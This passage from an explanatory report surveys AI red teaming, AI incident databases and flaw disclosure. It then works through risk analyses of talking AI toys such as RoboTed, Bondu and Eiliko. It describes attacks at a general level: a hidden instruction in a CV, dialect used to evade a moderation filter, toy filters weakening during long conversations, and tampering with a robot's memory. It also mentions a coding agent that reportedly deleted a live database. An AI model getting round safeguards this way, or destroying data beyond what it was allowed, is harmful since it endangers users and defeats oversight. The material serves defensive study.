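Several large companies combine these kinds of testing in one team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. The team began in 2018 by testing for security weaknesses and later added social harms such as hate speech, bias and content about self-harm.

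It describes both under the same five headings: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary person or a scammer who hides instructions in an email. In one operation, the "average user" asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. In another operation, testers played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves.

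Test planning starts with the possible impact and works back to its causes, much as STPA starts with losses. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone deliberately tries to extract it, but they complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

They also find social harms harder to measure than security weaknesses, which they argue are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. After one harmful reply, a tester may not know how often it would recur, why it happened or whether everyone would call it harmful. Security weaknesses are harder to rate than they suggest, since many of the security professionals in Wunder and colleagues' study later disagreed with their own severity ratings. But the two kinds of problem do differ in reproducibility. In one Microsoft operation, an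 outdated video component could have let an attacker reach internal systems, and the product's developers fixed it by updating and isolating the component. Gender bias in generated pictures shows only across many of them, and is harder to remove with an update.

A joint team still needs different evidence for different problems. Microsoft's team uses software to send large numbers of prompts, but relies on specialists to judge medical answers and on people to judge replies to someone in distress. The testers see a lot of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that they be free to stop and have access to mental-health support.

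The paper reports five case studies but not how many problems each kind of testing found. It also does not track the fixes, which are the product teams' responsibility. It is good evidence that one team can test for both security problems and social harm, but it cannot show whether that team finds more problems than two separate teams would.

### Gaps in red teaming

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover or how to report it. Some testers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues warn that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure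 people without protecting them.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teams concentrate too much on the model and should examine the whole project, beginning with whether it needs AI at all. At the council, such a team would question the manager's target of fewer calls to staff, which testers could not discover by sending messages to the chatbot. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that the test data practitioners create tends to leave out the context, the type of interaction and who the user is. A tester with such data could not distinguish users of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa from gym members.

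Test results can depend as much on the testers as on the system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, who is on the red team, its instructions, the number of attempts and the model's access to tools can change what it finds. A red team's failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates are valid measurements of a system's safety. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time against each of two systems. A team that tries it once on the first system has a 2% chance of success, while a team that tries it 100 times on the second has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A newspaper could easily report these results as if the first system were 40 times safer than the second.

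Many exercises also stop as soon as harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out. They do not establish whether the content lets a user do anything she couldn't do with a search engine. Somebody who got another resident's address from a chatbot would clearly gain something, but a vague and partly wrong description of a weapon might help nobody.

ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards organisations, registered a project in April 2025 to develop guidance on AI red teaming. A related ISO/IEC proposal covers how to test systems that produce text and how to document the results. A shared method would make reports easier to compare, but people would still have to decide which harms to look for in each service.

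### What a test report should state

Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning and reporting a red-teaming exercise. The table adapts them to the benefits chatbot, with invented answers.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The system | The version of 3 March, including the council's instructions, search step and filters |
| The testers | Two security specialists, a benefits adviser and six residents, two of whom write in Spanish; nobody with mental-health training |
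| The time spent | Five working days and 900 conversations, the longest with 40 messages |
| Instructions and access | Testers read the chatbot's instructions but had no access to the inside of the rented model |
| The harms they looked for | Wrong refusals, leaked conversations, worse answers in Spanish and bad replies to people in distress |
| The results | Failures and attempts for each harm, who judged them, and whether staff retested after each repair |
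| What they did not try | Conversations over several days, other languages, and attacks on the model's supplier |

Without the last row, a manager may make the common mistake of assuming that Polish works because the report mentions no problems in it. In the example, she should also be cautious about the results for people in distress, because nobody with mental-health training took part.

Published reports often leave out even basic details. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) draws on 228 works, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated methods. Some researchers published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. A deployer can reasonably withhold the exact wording of an attack and still publish the number of attempts and failures.

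The report also goes out of date. Woolslayer points out in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that models, safeguards and data connections change after launch, so a single check before release is not enough. His employer, HackerOne, sells services for finding and reporting vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in more testing, but the DPD chatbot, which began swearing after an update, supports his point. The council could keep the conversations that revealed failures and rerun them after every change to the model, instructions or documents.

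### A search for attacks that did harm

In November 2023 Tuovinen and Halunen tried to find out how often attacks on AI had hurt anyone. They searched four collections of AI cases: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, Where in the World is AI? and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). They also searched two cybersecurity databases, the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. A case had to meet four criteria to be included.

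| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incident | A reliable report describes a real event |
| Intrusion | Somebody deliberately exploited a weakness |
| Impact | The event caused demonstrable harm |
| Intelligence | The weakness was in an AI component |

Six cases met all four criteria. Another 27 met three and part of the fourth, and eight might have been relevant but lacked detail. None of these 41 cases came from the two cybersecurity databases.

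Three of the six were Tay, the hijacked Twitter bot remoteli.io and the tax fraud that relied on a face check. In the fourth, people slightly altered Facebook posts so that COVID-19 disinformation would get past the filters. In the fifth, people uploaded many versions of a suicide video to TikTok to evade its moderation. In the sixth, somebody replaced a component used by PyTorch, a popular library for building AI, with a malicious one.

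For Tay, Facebook and TikTok, the harm was the hate speech, disinformation and traumatic video that users saw. Three of the six clearest cases of AI exploitation were therefore also cases of ethical harm, which is some support for analysing the two together. But six cases are far too few to give a meaningful percentage, and even these are debatable. The PyTorch attack looks like ordinary software tampering, and the only recorded harm from remoteli.io is that the bot did things its owner had not intended.

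Most of the 27 partial matches were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. The partial matches and the eight possible ones included attacks on face and voice recognition, moderation filters, chatbots and vehicles. Some let an outsider spy through the sensors of a customer-service robot, which is a worrying precedent for any device with a microphone in a child's bedroom.

### Why the search found so little

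Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations. Criminals may rarely exploit AI weaknesses. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Reports may exist in places the search did not cover, such as security companies' private records. The databases may also contain relevant cases that the search missed. The researchers suspect that all four played a part, but their data cannot show how much each one mattered.

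The researchers searched the two largest AI collections for words such as "attack", "breach" and "hack", then read the results. To illustrate the fourth explanation, suppose a newspaper reports that a recruitment chatbot unfairly rejected good applicants, but the reporter never learns that a rival's CV contained a hidden instruction. The article would contain none of those words, so the search would miss it.

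The databases also had problems. At the time, the AI Incident Database contained about 650 incidents and AIAAIC about 1,400, not all of them about AI. AVID, the only one of the four designed for vulnerabilities, had fewer than 50 entries. Some appeared twice, once as a vulnerability and once as a report. One contained placeholder text, and another described the wrong case. AVID also listed a faked video of Ukraine's president, although the AI tool used to make it had probably worked as its user wanted.

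The search took place only a year after ChatGPT's release, so its count is a poor guide to attacks on today's chatbots. It is also hard to compare with later collections. Stanley and Lettie's 52 chatbot incidents from June 2024, for instance, did not have to involve an attacker, so the difference between six and 52 does not measure a rise in attacks.

The four criteria also exclude much of the harm that AI causes. Air Canada's wrong advice involved no intrusion. The unauthorised instructions given to Grok exposed a weakness in xAI's review process, not in an AI component. Bisconti and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, also without an intruder. The criteria suit Tuovinen and Halunen's question, but a deployer who used them to decide what to record would leave out most of its useful cases.

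### A flaw that is both a bias and a vulnerability

It is not always obvious where to record a flaw, because some flaws are both biases and vulnerabilities. In Kim and colleagues' tests, for example, OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in standard American English. Services that rely on such a filter may protect people who write in Jamaican English less well, and anyone can write in Jamaican English to try to get past the filter.

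Someone who discovered this in a public chatbot could report it in several places, none of them quite suitable. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists weaknesses that attackers have already used. The AI Incident Database collects events, and the flaw may not have caused one yet. A discrimination regulator may want to hear from a person who has suffered discrimination. AVID would probably accept the flaw, because it defines a vulnerability broadly as evidence of an AI failure mode. Tuovinen and Halunen reasonably criticise that definition for including ordinary defects, but its breadth would help here.

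If only one team receives the report, it could improve its own measure while making the other team's worse. A security team might tighten the filter for Jamaican English, which would stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests from people who write that way. A fairness team might loosen the filter to reduce wrongful blocking, which would let more attacks through.

New security standards may not solve this. The European standard EN 304 223, published on 15 January 2026, sets out 13 principles for protecting AI systems from design to end of life, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. IDM lists threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A company could address all of the listed threats without having anyone to read a report about dialects.

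### Disclosure, bounties and legal duties

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Outside researchers would report any AI flaw in a standard form, whether it concerned safety, security or another unwanted effect. Companies would run programmes to receive these reports and promise not to take legal action against people who had tested in good faith. A shared channel would pass each report to other companies whose systems might have the same flaw. This channel would be particularly useful for public chatbots, since hundreds of deployers may rent the same model without knowing about each other.

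Some companies have experimented with paying people to report flaws, usually one kind at a time. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the program that cropped users' pictures. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces altered to look slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. Payment attracts people with the right skills, but it also directs them towards the flaws the company has chosen to pay for. Anthropic's reward, for example, would not have covered a report that a chatbot gave worse advice in Spanish.

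Legal duties to report failures are similarly divided. Data-protection law in Britain and the EU generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That duty would cover the benefits chatbot's leaked conversations but not its wrong refusals. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but it focuses on catastrophic harm.

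The EU AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include certain violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious injuries. However, the duty to report them falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. Most of the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, so the Act will probably produce few reports about public chatbots before then.

Without waiting for any of this, the council could publish one address for every kind of complaint about the chatbot and have the security team, the privacy officer and a benefits adviser read each report together. A complaint form would ask what happened, who was affected and whether somebody could make it happen on purpose. A resident may not know the answer to the last question, but the security team can try to reproduce the problem that afternoon.

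## A worked analysis of a talking toy

A talking toy may say something harmful when a four-year-old is alone with it, and she cannot file a complaint. Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary talking robot bear called RoboTed in 2020, before toy makers could pay for access to language models as capable as today's. Several real toys have since failed in public, so we can compare the assessment with what happened and then redo it as a combined analysis.

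### RoboTed

Winfield and Winkle designed the bear to recognise its owner's face and name, react to hugs and tickles, tell stories that a child can interrupt with questions, and teach songs. It could also act as a child minder, letting parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. The bear has cameras for eyes and motors that let it shuffle and crawl. It talks using a chatbot on the internet.

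Winfield and Winkle drew on BS 8611's list of ethical hazards, added some of their own and sorted them all into four groups. They rated the likelihood of each risk as High, Medium or Low.

| Group | Hazards and ratings |
|---|---|
| Physical | Tripping over the bear (Medium); an overheating battery (Medium) |
| Psychological | Too much trust by the child (High); too much trust by the parents (High); addiction (Medium); a belief that the bear has feelings (Medium); fear of a lifelike robot (Low) |
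| Privacy and security | Weak security (High); no data log for investigating accidents (High); theft of personal data (Medium) |
| Environmental | Unsustainable materials, difficult repairs and difficult recycling (all Medium) |

Most of their remedies were small design changes. The bear would make a noise when it crawled, and it might say it needed to sleep when a child had played for too long. But they thought parents could come to rely so heavily on the child-minder function, with such serious consequences, that the designers should remove it. Severity clearly influenced this decision, although their tables have no column for it.

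Winfield and other colleagues later used the method on a real toy, Purrble, a cuddly animal with a simulated heartbeat that slows when a child strokes it. Purrble does not talk, so we can learn little from it about the problems of toys that contain chatbots.

### Bondu

In January 2026 a neighbour asked a security researcher whether two AI toys she had ordered for her children from a company called Bondu were safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes what he and a friend found. After about 30 minutes, the friend found a web console that let anyone with a Google account log in. They could read the transcripts of every child's conversations with the toy, as well as children's names, birth dates, likes, dislikes and relatives' names. They could also restart the toys and update their built-in software. A separate flaw let them retrieve a child's profile by guessing its ID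 number.

The console exposed more than 50,000 chat logs, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. WIRED described the console as a portal for parents and staff, while Thacker says it was the company's main administration panel, not a parent portal.

Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after its chief executive received the report, and fixed the other flaws by the next day. But two hours had passed since the researchers first emailed the support team, and they had to contact the chief executive through LinkedIn. Bondu said its records showed no access by anyone else. Thacker praised the company's response and some of its design, including automatic deletion of sound recordings and the lack of any way to listen through a toy's microphone.

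Bondu had advertised its attention to safety, but its public account of that work described 18 months spent on the toy's behaviour and did not mention security or privacy, as Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) points out. The toy's behaviour also had problems. In tests by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's media, the toy told a tester where to find unsafe objects at home. It advised the tester to ask a grown-up before touching sharp objects but did not treat the tester's question as a possible sign of self-harm, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

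These findings are more worrying together than separately. If a child had asked the toy such a question, a stranger could have read it, and perhaps nobody would have warned her parents.

### Energize Lab

The Chinese company Energize Lab sells pocket-sized robots called Eilik and Eiliko. In October 2026 The Verge reported that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports about 8.3 million conversations. The two counts may cover different databases or dates.

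Cybernews explains why the weakness gave Azdoufal so much control. The robot sends speech to the company's servers, which transcribe it, generate a reply with a language model and return that reply in a synthetic voice. Every address in the app used an unencrypted connection, and some of the systems required no login. A stranger could therefore replace the model, the voice or the instructions that shaped the robot's personality, and the owner would see no sign of the change.

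In an agreed test, Azdoufal altered the memory of a Verge reporter's robot. The robot called the reporter Martha, falsely said that both parents had been killed in a car crash, and claimed that the world was flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards still worked. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once, but his published tests involved only a few robots.

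The reporter had also asked whether the toy shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with ..." but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

The Verge tried for more than a month to reach Energize Lab, including through ten email addresses, but received no reply, according to a Russian account, *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026). Cybernews adds that hackers had already broken into one of the company's servers, so Azdoufal was evidently not the first outsider to get in. The earlier break-in does not show that the hackers read children's conversations.

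### PIRG's tests of seven toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested seven toys in November 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Nobody needed to break into the toys to get these answers.

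The toys' filters weakened as the conversations went on. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, said this began after about 20 minutes with the bunny and 30 to 40 minutes with the panda, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Both toys' replies were at first adapted to a child, but later they were not. Cross said it took extended questioning to get past the safeguards, so the tests do not show how often a child would hear such answers.

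The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its filters. A young child could therefore hear responses influenced by an earlier conversation with an adult or older sibling.

Whether some of the other findings are safety problems depends on the user's age. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that a toy yeti generally resisted mature subjects but suggested where to find potentially dangerous objects. According to Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese article, a PIRG representative in Maryland said that all seven toys suggested where to find such objects. An adult who asks a kitchen assistant where people keep batteries would expect an answer, so a filter designed for adults would not need to block it, but a small child given the same answer might swallow a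 battery.

Companies responded very differently to similar findings in 2025. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys, and in 2026 its Kumma bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had promised a detailed review, but its bunny failed again. After the 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys that PIRG had criticised. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands now need Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

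### How the 2020 assessment compares

Winfield and Winkle were right to worry about security and stolen data. They predicted that hackers could reach the bear's sensors and controls and badly frighten a child, as false news of her parents' deaths surely would. This was not difficult to predict in 2020, because three years earlier Germany's telecommunications regulator had banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla that strangers nearby could connect to and listen through.

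Their remedies fitted the later failures less well. They recommended encrypting the connection between the bear and its servers, and protecting passwords. Encryption would have closed one of Energize Lab's gaps, but it would not have secured the systems that required no login. Neither remedy would have helped at Bondu. The researchers who got into Bondu's data had logged in properly with their own accounts, and the system did not check whether those accounts had any right to see it.

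Winfield and Winkle rejected the child-minder function only because parents might trust it too much, but removing it was also a good decision for security. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a home robot with a flaw that let an attacker move it, record through its camera and speak to the family. The child minder would have given an intruder similar powers. Even without it, a console full of transcripts would have exposed the children's conversations.

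The largest omission is harmful speech. None of the four tables has an entry for a bear that talks about sex or tells a child where the knives are, although the design includes a chatbot and Tay had published hate speech four years earlier. The nearest entry concerns a child who believes that the bear has feelings for her. The suggested remedy is to avoid phrases such as "I like you", which would not stop the bear from explaining how to light a match. The advice is still useful, however. In tests by Common Sense Media, toys agreed when a child called them her best friend, and used phrases such as "I really look forward to our chats", according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

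The assessment also covers only one imagined bear in one home. With a real toy, a single weakness on the maker's servers can affect every home at once, and a likelihood rating for one bear does not reflect that.

These criticisms carry somewhat less weight because Winfield and Winkle were demonstrating a method on a fictional toy in a few pages, and they warned that the method might not expose every ethical risk.

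### Deleting data and keeping a log

Two of their recommendations seem to conflict. To limit theft, the maker should delete personal data from its servers immediately after use and be able to prove it. To make accidents easier to investigate, the bear should keep a log of its actions and responses. If the bear tells a child to climb onto a roof and there is no record, her parents may never find out why.

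Winfield and Winkle mostly avoid the conflict by storing the log inside the bear and keeping only the last few hours. An attacker who breaks into the company's servers then finds no conversations. He has to break into the bears one at a time, and gets only a few hours of one child's talk from each.

This works well for an accident that somebody notices at once, but badly when a child mentions on Saturday something the bear said on Tuesday. A button that saves the current log would help only if a parent pressed it in time. Keeping the log for a week would cover this case, but a parent, a relative or a later owner could then read much more of what the child had said in confidence.

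The maker also has to delete the right data. Bondu automatically deleted sound recordings but kept the transcripts, which were easier to search and contained most of what mattered. Energize Lab stated in its privacy policy that recordings would be deleted once its partners had processed them, but Azdoufal found short clips at public web addresses, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. Others therefore need to be able to check that data has been deleted, as Winfield and Winkle asked.

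They did not discuss a third demand, that the toy should remember the child. Bondu's system gave the language model her profile and earlier conversations. If the maker deletes everything, the bear greets her as a stranger each morning. The maker could instead store a few details in the bear, such as her name and favourite stories, and let her parents read and erase them.

### Scope and losses for a new RoboTed

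Suppose a small company decides to build the bear using a rented language model and sell 20,000 units. The company, its decisions and all the ratings below are invented, but they are based on real failures. The company accepts the 2020 decision to leave out the child minder.

The bear's scope is telling stories, answering questions about them and singing, for children aged four to eight. "A friend for your child" would be too broad, because a child tells a friend almost anything. The scope also has to match the advertisements and the supplier's terms. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. One toy for young children could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. The company therefore needs the supplier to agree in writing that children may use its model.

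Children will ask about other subjects anyway, so the company writes replies in advance for questions about sex, injuries, dangerous objects and wanting to die. It lists brothers, sisters, visiting friends and the buyer of a second-hand bear as users. It also includes people who never speak to the bear, because PIRG found that two toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on.

| Loss | Who would object to it |
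|---|---|
| A child injures herself or somebody else | The child, her family and anyone she hurts |
| The bear frightens or humiliates a child, or talks to her about sex | The child and her parents |
| A stranger learns what a child said or where she lives | The child and her family |
| A child withdraws from other people because she prefers the bear | The child, her friends and her family |
| The bear records someone who never agreed to it | Visitors, neighbours and other people in the home |
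| Families throw away thousands of bears when the company closes its servers | Owners and the public |

The missing data log belongs in the next step, which looks for missing information. It is not on this list because it harms nobody by itself.

### Who controls the bear

The company's managers are at the top of the control structure and set targets for sales and use. Below them, engineers write the bear's instructions and filters and send updates to the bears. The model's supplier also influences what the bear says, and could change the model without knowing that the bear's users are four years old. The bear suggests things to the child, who decides whether to do them. Her parents can restrict the bear through an app or take it away.

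Very little information about harm reaches the toy company's managers. The child may not know that anything is wrong, and her parents are often in another room. The managers see how long children play, so if the bear gives a disturbing answer and the child keeps asking about it, the longer conversation looks like a success. A company that charges monthly for the chatbot, as Alilo does, has a financial reason not to fix this.

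The diagram also shows the staff console as a way to control the bears, whereas a security review might list it only as a store of confidential data. An engineer who can send updates through the console controls every bear. An intruder who logs in takes the engineer's place in the structure and can speak to 20,000 children. A retailer that approves toys before selling them, as Amazon now says it does, is also a controller, but it can judge only the evidence it asks for.

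### Three ways for the bear to cause harm

In this example, a toy company's managers want children to confide in its talking bear, so the engineers instruct the bear to promise secrecy and store what each child says. The bear's console accepts any Google account. A stranger logs in, reads that a girl misses her grandfather, changes the bear's memory and has it tell her that her grandfather is waiting outside. She opens the front door at night. Promising secrecy while storing her words was an ethical failing that led her to trust the bear and gave the stranger the details for the lie. The open login was a security vulnerability that gave the stranger access to the bear. Together they created a safety risk, because the girl could be physically injured.

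A 13-year-old boy spends 40 minutes trying to make the bear say rude things, which is deliberate but hardly malicious. The bear stores the conversation and continues in the same way the next morning, so when the boy's four-year-old sister asks what is in the kitchen drawers, it tells her about the knives. A team looking for outside attackers would probably miss the brother, and testers who always used a new bear would miss his effect on the answers his sister gets.

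On three evenings, an eight-year-old boy asks the bear about dying. Each time, it gives the reply that a psychologist wrote and suggests talking to a grown-up. He tells nobody, and the company deletes each conversation at once, as it promised, so his parents do not know that he needs help. Although every part of the system works as designed and the reply passes a content test, the response may still be inadequate.

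### Rating the three scenarios

The company uses the same severity levels as the council and describes likelihood in words, because it has no bears in use yet.

| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger speaks through the bear | Irreversible | Plausible until outsiders have tested the console | Researchers could send updates to Bondu's toys and changed what Energize Lab's robots said |
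| An older brother changes the answers | Material, or irreversible if his sister hurts herself | High in homes with older children if the memory survives a restart | PIRG saw filters weaken in two toys, and one kept the effect after a restart |
| A privacy rule hides a warning | Irreversible | Unknown | Azdoufal's search for "suicide" found users asking about death, but their ages are not public |

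Percentages calculated from the real cases would be misleading. Two of PIRG's seven toys, or 29%, gave explicit answers. Even if the seven had been a random sample of AI toys, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 71%. But PIRG chose the toys, and its researchers pressed them hard. For hacked toys, the sample size is unknown because nobody knows how many other makers' systems researchers have checked.

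The company deals with the stranger first because one intruder could reach every child. It deals with the brother next because the remedy is cheap. It discusses the hidden warning separately with specialists, and does not treat "unknown" as low. It keeps overheating batteries and tripping on the list, with the remedies that Winfield and Winkle proposed.

### Safeguards for the bear

The company first reduces what an intruder could find. Its servers delete the text of each exchange after the reply, and the bear stores a few hours of encrypted logs and the short list of facts about the child. Parents can read both with a cable and a code, but not over the internet. This is less convenient, because a father at work cannot check what his daughter is asking the bear.

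Staff still need a console for repairs. Only named employees can log in, and the console checks their permission for each record. Nobody can use it to change what a bear says, because every update needs the approval of two people and a digital signature that the bear verifies. These controls also limit the harm a careless or malicious employee can do.

Winfield and Winkle suggested that the bear should "need to sleep" to prevent addiction. The same limit could also end a conversation before the filters weaken. The company sets it at 15 minutes, a little below the 20 minutes after which PIRG saw problems with the bunny. The limit would achieve little if the bear still remembered the conversation afterwards, so each session starts with only the original instructions and the list of facts. Someone could still get past the filters in five minutes, so a separate filter checks each reply without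 seeing the rest of the conversation.

The bear never promises to keep secrets. If a child asks, it says that the company's computers help it answer and that her parents can look at what it remembers. She may confide in it less, and the managers have to accept that children could use it less as a result.

The chatbot also has an off switch that leaves the recorded stories and songs working. PIRG praised Miko, another toy maker, for adding something similar. The switch lets parents choose whether their child uses the chatbot, and it lets the company disconnect the chatbot during an attack without turning every bear into waste or taking away a toy that a child loves.

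The hidden warning is harder to address. The company could send parents an alert whenever a child mentions dying or being hurt. This would help many children but would betray a child who was describing something a parent had done to her. It could also create a record that others might steal. Many alerts would be false alarms, triggered by children asking what happened to the wolf in a story.

The company decides that repeated questions will trigger a message home saying only that the child may want to talk about something sad, without quoting her. If she mentions being hurt by someone, the bear encourages her to tell a teacher or another adult she trusts and sends no message home. To remember that the subject came up, the bear keeps a count for seven days, but not her words. A child-protection specialist approves the rules and can change them, but the managers cannot. The two kinds of conversation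 are difficult to tell apart, so the bear will sometimes confuse them. Other specialists might reasonably choose different rules or conclude that no toy should hold these conversations. Common Sense Media (2026) recommends against AI toys for children of five and under, so the company also has to justify selling the bear to four-year-olds.

### Testing the bear

The tests are based on the scenarios. Adults stand in for children in the harmful conversations, and children take part only in ordinary play, with a parent present.

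| Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Log in to every company website with an unrelated Google account, then try other children's ID numbers | Any child's data appears |
| Tell the bear an invented phrase, wait a day and search all the servers for it | The phrase is still there |
| Try to change one bear's memory or instructions from outside the home | The bear accepts the change |
| Hold 100 one-hour conversations with the 15-minute limit switched off | The bear gives explicit answers, directions to dangerous objects or a promise of secrecy |
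| Spend 40 minutes trying to weaken the filters, restart the bear and ask a young child's questions | The answers are less safe than a new bear's |
| Ask harmless questions about bodies, death and cooking | The bear refuses to answer or frightens the child |
| Mention dying on three evenings, then mention being hurt by a parent | The message is missing in the first case, or goes home in the second |

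The second test resembles The Verge's, in which a reporter talked to a new robot and Azdoufal retrieved the conversation. It needs no special skill, and Energize Lab could have done it in an afternoon. The company also needs to ask the model's supplier what data the supplier keeps, because a search of the company's own servers would not reveal copies elsewhere.

Testers run the long conversations without the time limit to see whether the filters work on their own. If all 100 pass, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of similar conversations would fail. If each of the 20,000 bears had one such conversation a month, there could still be up to 600 failures a month. Most real sessions should be shorter and less demanding, so the actual number would probably be lower.

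The company repeats the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Before the first sale, it also publishes an address for reporting problems and makes sure somebody checks it at weekends. In Bondu's case, most of the delay came while the researchers looked for someone to tell, and the engineers acted quickly once they knew about the problem.

### The advantage of hindsight

The new analysis covers the failures at Bondu and Energize Lab and in PIRG's tests because it was written after them. This coverage is therefore not fair evidence that the combined method is better than Winfield and Winkle's. An analyst who had read the same news could have quickly added harmful speech and an open console to Winfield and Winkle's tables.

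The new list probably has gaps too. It barely covers children who do not speak the bear's main language, or two AI toys talking to each other in the same room. Nobody knows yet whether either matters more than the problems newspapers have already reported.

In a fairer comparison, several teams who had not followed the news about AI toys would analyse the 2020 description of RoboTed. Some would use the original method and others a combined one, all with the same amount of time. An independent group could then compare their lists with the real failures. Such teams would be hard to find now, so it might be easier to choose a product that is not yet on sale, seal the teams' lists and open them two years after its release.
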